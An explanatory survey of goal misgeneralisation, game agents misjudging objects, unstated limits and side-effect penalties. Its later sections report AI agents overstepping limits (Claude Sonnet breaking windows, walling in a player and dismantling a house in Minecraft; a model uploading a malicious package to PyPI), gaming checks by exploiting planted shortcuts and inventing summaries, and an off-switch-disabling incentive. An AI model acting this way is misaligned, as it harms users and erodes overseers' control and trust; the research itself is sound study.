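The most direct remedy is to train on some levels where the wrong goal earns little reward. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure, and more random levels reduced it further. Shah and colleagues fixed the shield problem by training the agent on 100-step games, which were long enough for it to experience play without monsters. Once the monsters were gone, it picked up shields about as often as an agent moving at random.

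A little variety in training is not always enough to teach an agent the true goal. When Langosco and colleagues let the cheese appear anywhere within a region near the corner, the mouse kept relying on location until the region was quite large. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* tested three mazes and varied the share of training levels in which the true goal and the proxy differed. With ordinary training on randomly drawn levels, agents kept failing in the corner maze and in keys and chests until this share reached about 10%. In a maze where the cheese usually lay on a dish, 1% was enough. The 2% figure from CoinRun therefore can't be assumed to hold for other games.

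If reaching the cheese earns 1 point and the cheese is in the corner in 99% of levels, an agent that always goes to the corner averages at least 0.99, while a perfect agent averages 1. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible average can therefore produce an agent with the wrong goal.

Minimax regret training looks at the worst level instead of the average. The regret of a policy π in a level θ is the reward it misses there,

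regret(π, θ) = (best possible reward in θ) − (reward of π in θ).

For the corner-seeking agent, regret is zero when the cheese is in the corner and close to 1 when the cheese is far from it. A second program, the adversary, searches for levels with high regret and gives them to the agent. The agent then trains on the informative 1% of levels much more often, until it learns to go to the cheese. The paper proves that if the agent can see the whole level and training brings its worst-case regret within a small amount ε of the lowest possible, its reward on any mixture of the levels will be within ε of the best possible.

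The adversary keeps a stock of levels where regret seems high, and a more advanced version also edits those levels to make similar ones. In the corner maze, every tested version learned the right goal when only 1% of the original levels distinguished it from the wrong one, and some did so with an even smaller share.

Regret is hard to measure because the best possible reward for a level is normally unknown. Researchers usually substitute the highest reward the agent has earned on that level. In keys and chests, the agent seldom does well by chance in levels with few chests, so its highest reward there stays low and its regret appears small. The adversary then selects too few of the levels that would teach the agent to stop hoarding. With this estimate, the more advanced method did worse than ordinary training. When the researchers calculated the best possible reward exactly, the same method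 worked in all three mazes, even when only one level in 100,000 distinguished between the goals.

If no levels separate the goals, an adversary that only reuses or slightly alters existing levels cannot find one that does. In further experiments, the method worked without separating levels at the start when its edits could create them, for instance by moving the cheese out of the corner. The method also assumes that the reward is correct in those unusual levels, which is a serious assumption because designers are most likely to overlook mistakes in situations they rarely see.

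### When the new levels carry no reward

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tried to correct the agent's goal in *CoinRun* without any reward from the new levels. Their method, concept extrapolation, uses differences between the old and new situations to identify other possible meanings of the reward. The agent first trained with the coin always on the right, then explored 50 new levels with randomly placed coins and saved the images. From these images and the agent's earlier experience, an algorithm produced two candidate rewards, one for reaching the right-hand side and one for getting the coin. A person looked at an example image for each and chose the coin reward. The agent then trained briefly on that reward.

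They tested the agents on 50,000 levels.

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---:|
| Simple program that always moves right | 55.50% |
| Standard trained agent | 59.13% |
| Concept extrapolation without the human choice | 65.42% |
| Concept extrapolation with the human choice | 71.70% |

The first row matters because coins often lie on the way, so an agent can collect them without seeking them. The standard agent did less than four percentage points better than a program that had no information about coins, and the researchers attribute the difference to its skill at avoiding monsters and holes. In one level, it jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely with the coin behind it, while the agent that used concept extrapolation went back for the coin.

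Armstrong and colleagues overstate their result when they claim in their subtitle to have solved goal misgeneralisation. Their best agent missed the coin in more than a quarter of the levels. They do not compare it with an agent trained on the true reward in the same levels, so it is unclear how many of those misses came from lack of skill. The algorithm is proprietary, the test covers one game, and the method needs access to the new kind of level before the agent has to perform in it. The human choice also helps only if the correct goal is among the candidates.

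An agent could instead ask for help when something looks wrong. Trinh and colleagues tested several rules that made their CoinRun agent ask when it was unsure which action to take. All of them improved its results, but the agent mostly asked at the far wall, after it had passed the coin. Asking at random moments worked significantly better. Detecting unusual observations from the agent's internal representation worked about as well as random asking, but the resulting requests were unrelated to the appearance of a misplaced coin.

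Continued learning can eventually correct a wrong goal, but the damage done before then may be permanent. Shah and colleagues rewarded an agent for chopping trees in a world where trees grew back faster when more of them remained. The agent became good at chopping, cleared nearly all the trees and earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to leave some standing. In a version where trees could not grow back once all of them were gone, the agent still cut down the last one.

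## Language-model agents that misjudge objects and tools

The agent that hoarded keys learned the habit in its own training mazes. A language-model agent may be new to a game, but it brings ideas about keys, chests and potions from a great many other sources, and some of them don't fit. It can then spend hours on something useless, even though no faulty reward encourages it. These errors differ from specification gaming, including the deliberate exploits that language models sometimes find, because the agent is pursuing the goal its designer set and a mistake about an object hinders it.

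An agent that has to open a chest can make four different mistakes that waste about the same amount of time. It may search for a silver key that the game doesn't contain, mistake a candlestick for a key, correctly recognise two keys but pick up the red one when the chest needs the blue one, or hold the right key and try to dig with it. Better vision would help with the candlestick but not with the silver key, which the agent never sees. The agent could ask the player which key to use, but only the game's rules determine whether a key can dig.

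### An item from the remakes

Gemini 2.5 Pro made the silver-key mistake in 2025 while playing Pokémon Blue, one of the original games from the 1990s. Thirsty guards block the way into one of the cities. In the original games, the player gets past them with a drink from a vending machine, but in the later remakes the player needs an item called Tea. According to Google's technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), the model concluded several times that it needed the Tea and spent many hours looking for it.

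Searching does little to correct an agent's false belief that an item exists. Suppose the agent assigns a 95% probability to the item existing and, if it does exist, considers it equally likely to be in any of 20 places. If the agent searches ten of them and finds nothing, the probability should still be about 90%. A model trained on thousands of pages that mention the item in the remakes may start with an even higher probability, and it may also lose track of which places it has searched.

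For a second playthrough, the model was told to play as if for the first time and to disregard what it knew about the game. Google reports that this seemed to work in part, since the model avoided several mix-ups with other games, but that it may also have kept the model from using helpful knowledge in a few important places. Such a loss is predictable because the model cannot tell which of its memories come from the wrong version, so if it follows the instruction it disregards the correct ones too. With only one playthrough of each kind, the comparison is anecdotal and can't show how large either effect was.

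In Voyager, a Minecraft agent that Wang and colleagues built in 2023, GPT-4 proposed tasks and wrote the code to carry them out. It sometimes proposed making a copper sword, which did not exist in Minecraft at the time. The game's developers added copper swords in 2025, so the same proposal would now be sensible. Whether an object exists can depend on the version of the game, which a screenshot seldom shows.

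### What prior knowledge is worth

To judge whether an agent would be safer with no assumptions about objects, it helps to know how much people rely on theirs. Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, measured how much worse people play without them. They built a small platform game in which the player has to fetch a key and reach a door while avoiding spikes and an angry pink creature. They then changed how the game looked but kept its structure, reward and shortest route the same. A different group of 120 people played each version, with no instructions about the goal.

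| Version of the game | Average time (minutes) | Average deaths |
|---|---:|---:|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders look normal but need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 |
| Objects drawn as plain coloured blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Empty space filled with textures like those of platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Objects drawn as misleading things | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| All of this visual knowledge about objects made useless | 20 | 40 |

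The fourth version hides affordances. Players can no longer see where they can stand or climb, but the key, door and spikes look normal. People took about 2.6 times as long to finish it. Plain blocks, which hid what the objects were for, had a similar effect. In the original, nearly everyone reached the key before the door, but with plain blocks only 42 of the 120 did. The 20-minute figure probably understates the difficulty of the last version, since many people gave up and the researchers had to more than double the pay to keep them playing.

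The version with misleading pictures most closely resembles the hunt for Tea. Dubey and colleagues drew the enemy and the spikes as coins and ice cream, the ladders as fire, and the key and the door as things to avoid. People needed 6.1 minutes with these pictures, significantly longer than the 4.3 minutes they needed with pictures that had no meaning. Both groups still did far better than people who could not use any visual knowledge of objects.

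An agent without such knowledge can't be misled by a picture of a ladder, but it has to discover by trial and error what a person sees at a glance. In a simpler game of the same kind, Dubey and colleagues compared people with a reinforcement-learning agent that started from scratch. People needed about 3,000 key presses with the normal pictures and 6,500 with uninformative ones, while the agent needed about four million with either. Few designers would accept such slow learning, so the practical problem is to keep the knowledge and catch the cases where it is wrong.

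### Unfamiliar games taken for familiar ones

ARC-AGI-3, a set of abstract turn-based games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, tests how agents cope when nobody explains the rules, the controls or the goal. In May, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7. One of three common failures was mistaking a game for one the models already knew. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* lists Tetris, Frogger, Sokoban, Breakout, Pong and Boulder Dash among the games they thought they were playing.

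An error about a single object can spread to the whole plan. If the agent mistakes a bar near the bottom of the screen for the paddle in Breakout, it then takes a nearby square for the ball and the coloured blocks for targets, and assumes the goal is to clear them. Every one of these labels can be wrong, but each makes the others look more plausible, so the agent uses up its actions playing the wrong game.

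Those scores understate what the models achieved because of how ARC Prize calculates them. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the score for a level is a middle-ranking human player's number of actions divided by the agent's, squared. If the person needs 20 actions and the agent 40, the agent gets (20/40)², or 25%. If the agent needs 200, it gets 1%. An agent that clears a level after a long detour therefore scores almost the same as one that never clears it. This makes the benchmark a poor measure of how many games an agent finishes, but sensitive to the actions it wastes when it misjudges an object.

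Other benchmarks help show how much of the failure begins with misperception. *GameWorld* tested 18 agents on 170 tasks in 34 browser games, allowing 100 actions per task and pausing the game while the model chose its next move. The best agent, which used Gemini 3 Flash, completed 21.2% of the tasks. The score for a human new to the games, based on a single computer-science student, was 55.3% with the same action limit. The researchers describe four kinds of failure: agents misread objects or the screen layout, carry out a good plan at the wrong moment, ignore instructions, or forget what they have already tried. They give no percentages for these failures, so it is unclear which mattered most.

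In *AgentVQA*, Gupta, Konan and colleagues (2026) turned difficult moments from games, robotics and other settings into multiple-choice questions and sorted Gemini 3.1 Pro's wrong answers by cause. In games, 71% came from misreading what was on the screen. Across all the settings, the model seldom misunderstood the task. The 71% figure is imprecise because Gemini got only about 64 of the 200 games questions wrong and did most of the sorting itself, with people checking a sample. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) covers everyday scenes rather than games, but it draws on far more cases. It attributes 53% of 8,573 failures by 24 models to perception, and 20% of all failures specifically to mistaking an object, person or role for something else.

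*DiG-bench* (2026) tested the role of vision more directly by replacing the coloured grids in five of the public ARC-AGI-3 games with short strings of text. Gemini 3.1 Pro cleared every level, and people no longer needed fewer steps than the model. Much of the difficulty therefore seems to be visual. But some of the original puzzles are spatial and have no exact equivalent in text, so the rewriting may also have made the games easier to reason about.

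### The right kind of object, but the wrong one

An agent that recognises every mug in a kitchen can still bring the wrong mug. It has mistaken the instance, meaning the particular object the instruction refers to, so checking the object's category will not reveal the error.

In *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents*, Albinhassan, Russo and colleagues (2026) tested vision-language models on 134 household tasks in ALFWorld, a simulated home where an agent may have to find an object, heat or clean it, and put it away. In the simplest setup, the model received the current view and chose one action at a time. Averaged over three sizes of the open model Qwen3.5, 39.8% of tasks failed at what the researchers call grounding, another 48.8% ended without reaching the goal, and only about 11% succeeded.

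"Grounding" errors here include choosing the wrong instance of an object, choosing one the agent can't reach, trying an action before its conditions hold, and giving a command that the simulator can't match to anything. Trying to put an apple into a closed fridge counts as a grounding failure even if the agent has found the right apple and the right fridge. So the 39.8% is only an upper limit on wrong-instance errors.

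A comparison with another simulated home suggests that instances do matter. In VirtualHome, the same models ended 64.2% of tasks without reaching the goal, and their success rates imply that only about 10% of tasks failed at grounding. Albinhassan and colleagues attribute the difference to ALFWorld's scenes, which have more objects and containers to tell apart. But ALFWorld's chores also take more steps, which gives an agent more chances to attempt something impossible.

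Mi, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Exploratory, Communicative, and Deployable*, went further by deliberately adding lookalikes. Their simulated robot fetches and moves things around a home. Gemini 3 Pro succeeded 81.9% of the time on a set of tasks where the only distractors were furniture, but 39.3% of the time on a set that also had distracting objects, such as others of the same kind as the target. GPT-5 fell from 68.1% to 30.4%. The two sets contain different tasks, so the lookalikes may not explain the entire drop. But the researchers also examined 53 failures of an agent they had trained themselves, and 25 came from confusing objects, more than from any other cause.

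Sometimes an agent cannot identify the right object just by looking. In one example, a person asks for snacks from the dining table, and the robot finds some bread and two different doughnuts. The instruction fits all three, but the person would have preferred the white doughnut. An agent that picks one without asking may bring the wrong thing even if it has perceived everything correctly.

To test this, Mi and colleagues wrote 65 tasks with deliberately vague instructions and let the agents ask a simulated user questions. Gemini 3 Pro succeeded in 53.8% of the tasks, GPT-5 in 52.3%, and the researchers' own much smaller agent in 56.9% after training that rewarded useful questions. On a physical robot, this smaller agent succeeded in 55% of the vague tasks. It asked an average of 0.55 questions per vague task, so it asked nothing in at least 45% of them. It asked more often, 0.90 times per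 task, when it had to open or close furniture, although the benchmark doesn't deliberately make those instructions vague. These averages suggest that the agent was bad at recognising when it needed to ask, though they don't prove that it failed in the tasks where it asked nothing.

### Uses that an object doesn't have

An agent may also have the right object but be wrong about what that object can do. In Minecraft, Voyager's language model tended to use cobblestone as furnace fuel, although cobblestone doesn't burn in the game. One likely reason is that text about Minecraft often mentions cobblestone and furnaces together, since players build furnaces out of cobblestone and smelt cobblestone in them to make ordinary stone. A model can learn that association without learning which furnace slot the cobblestone goes into.

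This mistake wastes less time than the search for Tea because the agent can see right away that the furnace hasn't lit, and it can then try coal. A mistaken use wastes more time when the failure could have another cause. If a key doesn't open a door, the agent may have the wrong key, be standing too far away, or be facing a door that never opens, and the screen can look the same in all three cases.

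Counting the commands that a game rejects misses such errors, because the check only establishes that a command exists and that the agent wrote it properly. "Press the use key" is valid whether the agent is holding coal or cobblestone. *GameWorld* found that on average only 0.8% of the agents' actions were invalid. For the agents that used GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3 Flash, the rate rounded to 0.0%, yet these agents failed nearly four tasks in five. Filters that test whether an action can work in the current situation are a separate remedy, and they require much more information about the game.

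In ARC-AGI-3, models often discovered what an action did but not how to use it to win. According to The Decoder, Opus 4.7 worked out that a button rotated objects but did not grasp how the game as a whole worked. In another game, it found the correct method, rotating a piece and then placing it, at step 23. This did little good, because the model then aimed for the wrong target and measured its success by a progress bar that did not exist.

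People make this kind of mistake too. When Dubey and colleagues changed how the ladders worked but not how they looked, players took twice as long to finish. But they did finish, which meant giving up a belief about ladders that had held in other games. ARC Prize's replays, by contrast, include many cases in which a model settled on a wrong idea and did not abandon it.

### Do better models stop making these mistakes?

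Scores on ARC-AGI-3 have risen sharply since May. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with one adapted to the model. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports a score of 100% for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, with the adapted harness. Because wasted actions lower the score so much, a model that scores near 100% can have made almost no long detours after imaginary objects. GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels.

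According to ARC Prize, GPT-6 Astra turned each unfamiliar game into a compact set of logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking the state. An agent that works this way can still mistake a bar for a paddle at first. But the label now implies something testable, for instance that the square will bounce off the bar, and the next few moves can refute it. Kepler, a harness described in *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era*, makes such tests explicit by having the model write its theory of the game as a program and checking the program against recorded moves. With Claude Opus 5, it scored 100 on all 25 public games, although its developer had worked on those games beforehand.

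GPT-6 Astra's score also depended heavily on the harness. At the same "high" reasoning setting, the model scored 54.8% with the standard harness, which carries over only the notes the model saves, and 99.9% with the adapted one, which also preserves its earlier reasoning. The model's visual ability was the same in both cases, so some apparent misjudgments may happen because the agent has forgotten objects it identified correctly many moves earlier.

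ARC-AGI-3 can't test whether a model misremembers things like guards, drinks or furnaces, because its designers limited the games to very basic concepts. A perfect score is good evidence that a model avoids misreading shapes and drawing false analogies, but weak evidence that it avoids confusing items from different versions of a game. Completing a commercial game is a better test of that confusion, and OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* mentions that GPT-5.6 Sol has beaten Pokémon FireRed using only the screen image. But FireRed is one of the remakes that contain the Tea, so a model that looks for it there isn't making this mistake.

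In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested perception in 18 recent models with 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. The researchers also estimated how often a model would answer all four variants correctly four times each, which takes 16 correct answers in a row. The same five models averaged 85.8% on that measure.

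If a model had an independent 2% chance of error on every question, it would get 16 in a row right only 0.98¹⁶, or about 72%, of the time. With a 4% chance, it would do so 52% of the time. The actual rates, between 80.5% and 92.4%, are considerably higher, so the mistakes must be concentrated in certain groups of questions that a model gets wrong repeatedly, while it almost never errs on the rest.

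Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers. Some of that is expected because 58% of the questions include a picture, but extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with text. A model that has misread a picture tends to reason carefully from the misreading. The test probably makes the models look less reliable than they are in ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one slightly older model had got wrong. Individual volunteers answered the original question from each group correctly 90.8% of the time.

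*HumanSightBench* (2026) includes an example of such a repeatable error. GPT-6 Astra was asked three times where a person in a picture was looking, and each time it answered that the person was looking towards the observer. The person's head faced forwards, but the eyes pointed to the left. Three other models gave the same wrong answer every time. The researchers selected this case as one of a few illustrations and do not claim to know how common such errors are.

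Better models make far fewer mistakes about objects, but they still make some, at least where the mistake begins with perception. No comparable series of measurements exists for false memories of items and their uses, only anecdotes from older models. The remaining mistakes matter more in a game than in a quiz, because a game shows the agent the same door, key or guard hundreds of times. An object that the agent consistently misreads can block its progress however accurate it is on average. Asking the model about the same picture again will seldom correct such a mistake, but showing it a new picture may. Albinhassan and colleagues examined the few failures of their best household agents and found small objects that blended into the background, such as a fork on a tabletop, which the model often recognised only from close up.

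## Instructions that leave limits unsaid

An agent asked to deliver gold can correctly identify a window and its purpose, and still smash it on the way. It has carried out the instruction but crossed a limit that nobody stated, because people who ask for gold don't think to add that the agent shouldn't break windows.

### A helper that broke the windows

In 2024, an X user called repligate put two of Anthropic's language models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Opus, on a Minecraft server with human players. Micael reposted repligate's account on a forum in *AI trying to play Minecraft*. According to Tom's Guide's *Claude was given access to Minecraft and it built a mansion*, the models played through Mindcraft, a project that lets language models act in the game using text commands.

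Opus often forgot about the game because it got carried away role-playing in the chat. Sonnet pursued whatever goal the players gave it. When they asked for gold, it mined very effectively, kept notes on what hadn't worked, and left holes in the landscape that repligate often fell into. Sometimes it brought things back to a chest in the players' house. According to repligate, it never used the door or made a hole in the walls, but smashed the windows every time it went in or out.

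The players later asked Sonnet to protect them. It teleported from one player to the next every few seconds and killed any monsters nearby, which worked well. Then somebody asked it to protect repligate in particular. Sonnet wrote a routine that also built a barrier of blocks around repligate, and when repligate tried to run away, the routine adjusted and kept building. Repligate at first thought this was an attack.

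All this is one player's recollection, without logs or counts, from somebody who found the episode terrifying.

Ordinary code, rather than the language model, may have chosen the route through the windows. In a set-up like this, the model can name a destination and leave the code to work out how to get there. If the code looks for the path of least effort, and glass breaks faster than stone, the agent will break windows whichever model is giving the commands. Repligate also wondered whether the windows were the easiest way through. The barrier is harder to blame on the tools, because Sonnet wrote that routine itself. A wall does keep monsters out, but the request didn't mention that repligate wanted to keep playing.

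The blogger thezvi, in *AI #87*, passes on a similar story from the same period. Sonnet set out to build a treehouse and used a command to collect 15 jungle logs. The command did not distinguish logs in a tree from logs in a wall, so Sonnet began taking apart somebody's house until the owner noticed and told it to stop. Part of the problem was an object category. "Jungle log" was a correct label for every block the agent took, but it didn't indicate who had put the block there. A person playing with a mouse and keyboard would have had to walk up to the house and look at it, while an agent that acts through such commands may never look at a block before taking it.

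### A boundary written into the prompt

The obvious remedy is to state the limit. In *Detecting AI Agent Failure Modes in Simulations*, Michael Andrzejewski describes a Minecraft experiment that did so. The agent, named Diamond Maximizer, had to fill an area with diamonds without affecting anything outside it. The area was 100 blocks wide, 100 long and 320 high.

The agent acted by typing the game's commands. The most useful one, /fill, changes at most 32,768 blocks at a time, so filling the whole area takes about a hundred commands. After each set of commands, the software prompted the agent to continue. The agent always saw its original instructions, but only its ten most recent actions.

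At first, the agent tried any command that might produce diamonds, including some that created chests of diamonds or attached diamonds to creatures. These commands affected places outside the area and crashed the game. One cause was a selector that picks out entities, such as creatures and dropped items, wherever they are. A command that uses it doesn't need coordinates, so an agent could check that every coordinate it typed was inside the boundary and still change things far outside it. Neither the agent nor the system supervising it detected this at first.

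Andrzejewski then told the agent to use only /fill. This mostly solved that problem, but another appeared. For the first five to ten actions, the agent placed only diamond blocks. Around the 14th it began to place diamond ore, and at the 22nd it filled an area with gold ore. Over the next 20 actions it moved on to something like a castle of gold, glass and other showy materials. The change came at roughly the same point in several trials.

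Andrzejewski calls this goal drift. The proposed explanation is that the agent occasionally picks an unlikely word, such as "diamond_ore" instead of "diamond_block", and that the slip then stays in its recent history and makes further slips more likely. The instructions may also have contributed, because they asked the agent to use its power "creatively" and to maximise diamonds in every way possible. Diamond ore contains diamonds, so switching to it from diamond blocks was a defensible reading of the request, but switching to gold ore was not.

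A second language model, with no memory of earlier checks, periodically reviewed the agent's actions and restated the goal when the agent had strayed. None of the first five attempts had succeeded, but all five with the second model did, and the agent left its surroundings alone. This difference is unlikely to be luck, because if the chance of success had been the same throughout, five successes in ten attempts would all fall in the second group only once in 252 cases. But the early attempts may also have used an earlier prompt, so the second model may not account for all of the improvement.

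### A box in a corner

Researchers use the term "side effect" for an effect unrelated to an agent's main objective. Leike and colleagues reduced the problem to a room of a few squares, where a box blocks the agent's way to a goal. The agent can push the box one square at a time into an empty square, but it cannot pull it. If the agent takes the shortest route, it pushes the box down into a corner, where the box will stay for good, but if it takes a slightly longer route, it pushes the box to the right and can still push it back.

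The agent earns 50 points for reaching the goal and loses one point per step. A hidden score also subtracts 10 points if the box ends up in a corner, or 5 if it ends up against a wall. Suppose the short route takes five steps and leaves the box in a corner, while the long route takes seven and avoids both penalties. The short route then earns 45 visible points but has a hidden score of 35, and the long route scores 43 on both. As in the tomato garden, both learning algorithms optimized for the visible points, regardless of whether the box could be recovered.

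A designer could subtract points for the corner, but would then have to think of every vase, window and piece of furniture as well. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, looked for a penalty that needs no such list. Their idea is to charge the agent for making possible states of the world unreachable. At each step, the agent receives its ordinary reward minus β · d(s; s′), where

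d(s; s′) = (1/N) · Σₓ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0).

Here s is the state after the agent's action, and s′ is a baseline, such as the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing at that step. The sum runs over all N possible states x. In the simplest version, R(s; x) is 1 if the agent can get from s to x and 0 if it cannot. The penalty d is then the share of all states that the agent could have reached from the baseline but cannot reach from s. The designer chooses β, which sets how much the penalty counts relative to the task.

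For example, suppose a room of three squares by four contains only an agent and a box, and the box starts on one of the two middle squares. The box can be on any of the 12 squares and the agent on any of the other 11, so the room has 12 × 11 = 132 possible states. At the start, the agent can reach all of them. Once the box touches a wall, the agent can only push it along that wall, and once the box is in a corner, the agent can't move it at all.

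| Where the agent pushes the box | States it can still reach | Total penalty d |
|---|---:|---:|
| The other middle square | 132 | 0 |
| Against a long wall | 44 | 0.67 |
| Along that wall into a corner | 11 | 0.92 |

If pushing the box against the wall saves two steps, the agent gains 2 points and loses 0.67β by doing so. It will push the box there if β is below 3 and avoid it if β is above 3.

A cruder penalty would depend only on whether the agent can still get back to the baseline state. It would penalize the wall and the corner equally, and one broken vase as much as a hundred. This penalty failed in the original gridworld because both routes incur the same maximum penalty. Even on the careful route, the agent ends up on the wrong side of the box after pushing it back, so neither route lets it return to the exact starting state. Relative reachability, the penalty in the formula, led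 the agent to take the careful route.

### What the penalty gets wrong

The choice of baseline can itself cause bad behaviour. Krakovna and colleagues built a small game in which a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry person. If the baseline is the game's starting state, the sushi has to remain uneaten, so the agent learns to take it off the belt.

Comparing the world with one in which the agent never acted solves that problem but creates another. In a second test, the agent earns 50 points for taking a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. The vase would have broken without the agent, so most versions of the penalty deduct points at every later step while the vase is intact. The agent learns to collect the reward and then put the vase back on the belt.

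The baseline in the formula above, in which the agent skips only its latest action, avoids both problems. But some damage is delayed. When an agent puts a vase on a moving belt, nothing has broken yet, so the calculation must also include what would happen if the agent then did nothing. With this addition, relative reachability worked well in all three small worlds. However, Krakovna and colleagues chose β separately for each world by trying eight values and keeping the one with the best hidden score. This is a fair way to compare penalties, but a designer who had such a score could have used it as the reward.

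Doing nothing can also be a poor standard of comparison. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving a car on a winding road. If the agent did nothing, the car would crash, so an agent judged against that outcome receives no penalty for spilling coffee on the seats.

The calculation also grows quickly because it compares every state with every other, which means 132 × 132 = 17,424 pairs for the invented room with its single box. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that the exact measure is impractical for anything more complex than a gridworld.

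Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed a related penalty, attainable utility preservation, that scales better. The agent learns how well it could pursue a set of other goals, and receives a penalty whenever an action changes that ability compared with doing nothing. The other goals can be random, and in the paper's gridworlds as few as five were enough to make the agent avoid side effects. An action as drastic as wedging a box in a corner affects so many goals that a random handful will usually include some of them.

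This penalty counts gains as well as losses, which matters if the agent has an off-switch. An agent that disables the switch keeps options it would lose by shutting down, so a penalty on losses alone does not discourage it, while a penalty that also counts gains does. But Krakovna and colleagues point out that counting gains can also discourage the agent from improving things that people want improved.

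The effect of both penalties depends on their weight. Turner and colleagues found that above a certain weight their agent never finished its task. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) extends their method by adjusting the weight while the agent is running, to guarantee a limit on how often undesirable outcomes occur in the long run. This removes some of the guesswork, but the guarantee requires some way to recognise an undesirable outcome, even when it breaks a limit that nobody has written down.

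The Minecraft stories illustrate a more basic difficulty with penalizing an agent for lost possibilities. How hard a change is to undo is often a good guide to how much people mind it, but not always. Players can make new glass from sand, cut fresh logs, and dig their way out of a barrier, so the penalty would be small for the broken windows, the dismantled house or the trapped player. It would be larger for mining gold, which the players had asked for, because the ore does not grow back.

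### Tools that reach beyond the game

A game's rules define what counts as a move. An agent that can also open files on the computer running the game has other ways to win, which the rules rarely cover.

In a 2025 study of chess, Bondarenko, Volk and colleagues showed that reasoning models, which are language models trained to work through a problem at length before they answer, would exploit access to the code of the set-up. Roth, Samanta and colleagues explain in *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) that the agents had access to all of this code, and that a language model then read the record of each attempt to judge whether the agent had cheated. The chess study covered only one game, and a language model that acts as judge can be wrong.

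Roth and colleagues therefore built Hack-Verifiable TextArena, a test that needs no judge. It adds a simulated file system to 21 text-based games, including Wordle, Sudoku and Battleship. The researchers planted shortcuts in the file system, and the software records each time an agent takes one. They tested 12 models. Each model completed five runs of every game, playing it three times per run. The table gives the share of runs in which a model took the shortcut at least once, averaged across the models.

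| Planted shortcut | Runs in which agents took it |
|---|---:|
| Reading a hidden file that contains the solution | 12.7% |
| Exploiting a bug in the game's code | 34.8% |
| Reading the opponent's private instructions | 17.5% |
| Inserting text into what the opponent sees | 3.8% |
| Average of the four | 17.2% |

Individual models averaged between 8.5% (GPT-5.4) and 28.5% (Grok 4.1 Fast), but the same model's rate could differ widely between tests. GPT-5.4 never opened a hidden solution, yet it exploited bugs in 28% of runs. GLM-5.1 read its opponent's instructions in 60% of runs but tampered with what the opponent saw in only 5.7%, although the two files were in the same folder. A model's restraint in one test is therefore weak evidence of how it will behave in another. All these models date from May 2026 or earlier, so the figures may not hold for current ones.

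In further experiments with five of the models, agents generally took more shortcuts as the games got harder. For example, Roth and colleagues cut the number of guesses in Wordle from six to two and raised the number of disks in the Tower of Hanoi from three to seven. One likely reason is that an agent gains more from a shortcut when it would otherwise lose. The prompt also told the agents that file operations did not count as turns, so they could look around without using up their few guesses.

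Agents took fewer shortcuts when the solution was harder to find. Two models, Qwen 3.6 Plus and Kimi K2.5, opened the solution file in every run when the prompt gave its location, but never when they had to search for it. Giving an agent the location of the answer comes close to offering it the answer, so opening the file in those runs may not be cheating. Threatening in the prompt to replace a losing model had surprisingly little effect on most models, though the Claude and Gemini models took fewer shortcuts.

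The way a model is trained seems to matter more. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. Its eight tests involved office work, programming and multiple-choice questions rather than games. In one test, the model could reach a sales quota only by recording sales that did not qualify. In another, it had to summarise an article, but the file was empty, and it could pass the check by inventing a summary.

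Reasoning training raised the rate of such exploits by 32% to 170%. These are relative increases, so a model that exploited 20% of its opportunities before training would exploit 26% to 54% of them afterwards. The smallest increase came from a pair of models in which the earlier one had already learned from other models' written reasoning. On average, the rate rose by 43% in tests without programming and by 301%, to about four times its earlier level, in tests with programming.

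Part of the increase reflects ability, since some earlier models couldn't get far enough in the more complicated tests to exploit anything. The researchers could not tell whether the models learned to exploit flaws because training rewarded it or as a side effect of harmless practice at reasoning. Letting a trained model reason for longer had a weaker effect. All the models tested this way exploited flaws more at the high reasoning setting than at the low one, but for half of them the difference was within the margin of error.

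An agent may also be wrong about where the exercise ends. Anthropic investigated cybersecurity incidents involving its models and found that Claude tended to disregard or misinterpret evidence that it was on the real internet. In the incident that most concerned the company, Claude Mythos 5 went to great lengths to upload a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository from which people install most Python software. Anthropic also reports "recklessness", meaning a willingness to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task. Repligate described similar behavior in Minecraft, though the worst damage there was some broken glass.

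### Can an agent break a rule that nobody stated?

Leike and colleagues anticipated the complaint that their box-pushing test is unfair because it judges the agent by a score the agent never sees. They replied that designers will make mistakes, so agents should follow the spirit of an objective and not only the letter. This is a reasonable research goal, but it doesn't make the gridworld agent a rule-breaker. Nothing in the agent's experience suggested that the box mattered, so any omission was the designer's.

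A language model, by contrast, can often infer an unstated limit because it was trained on a lot of text about houses, cheating and being a good guest. It may still fail to do so in a particular case.

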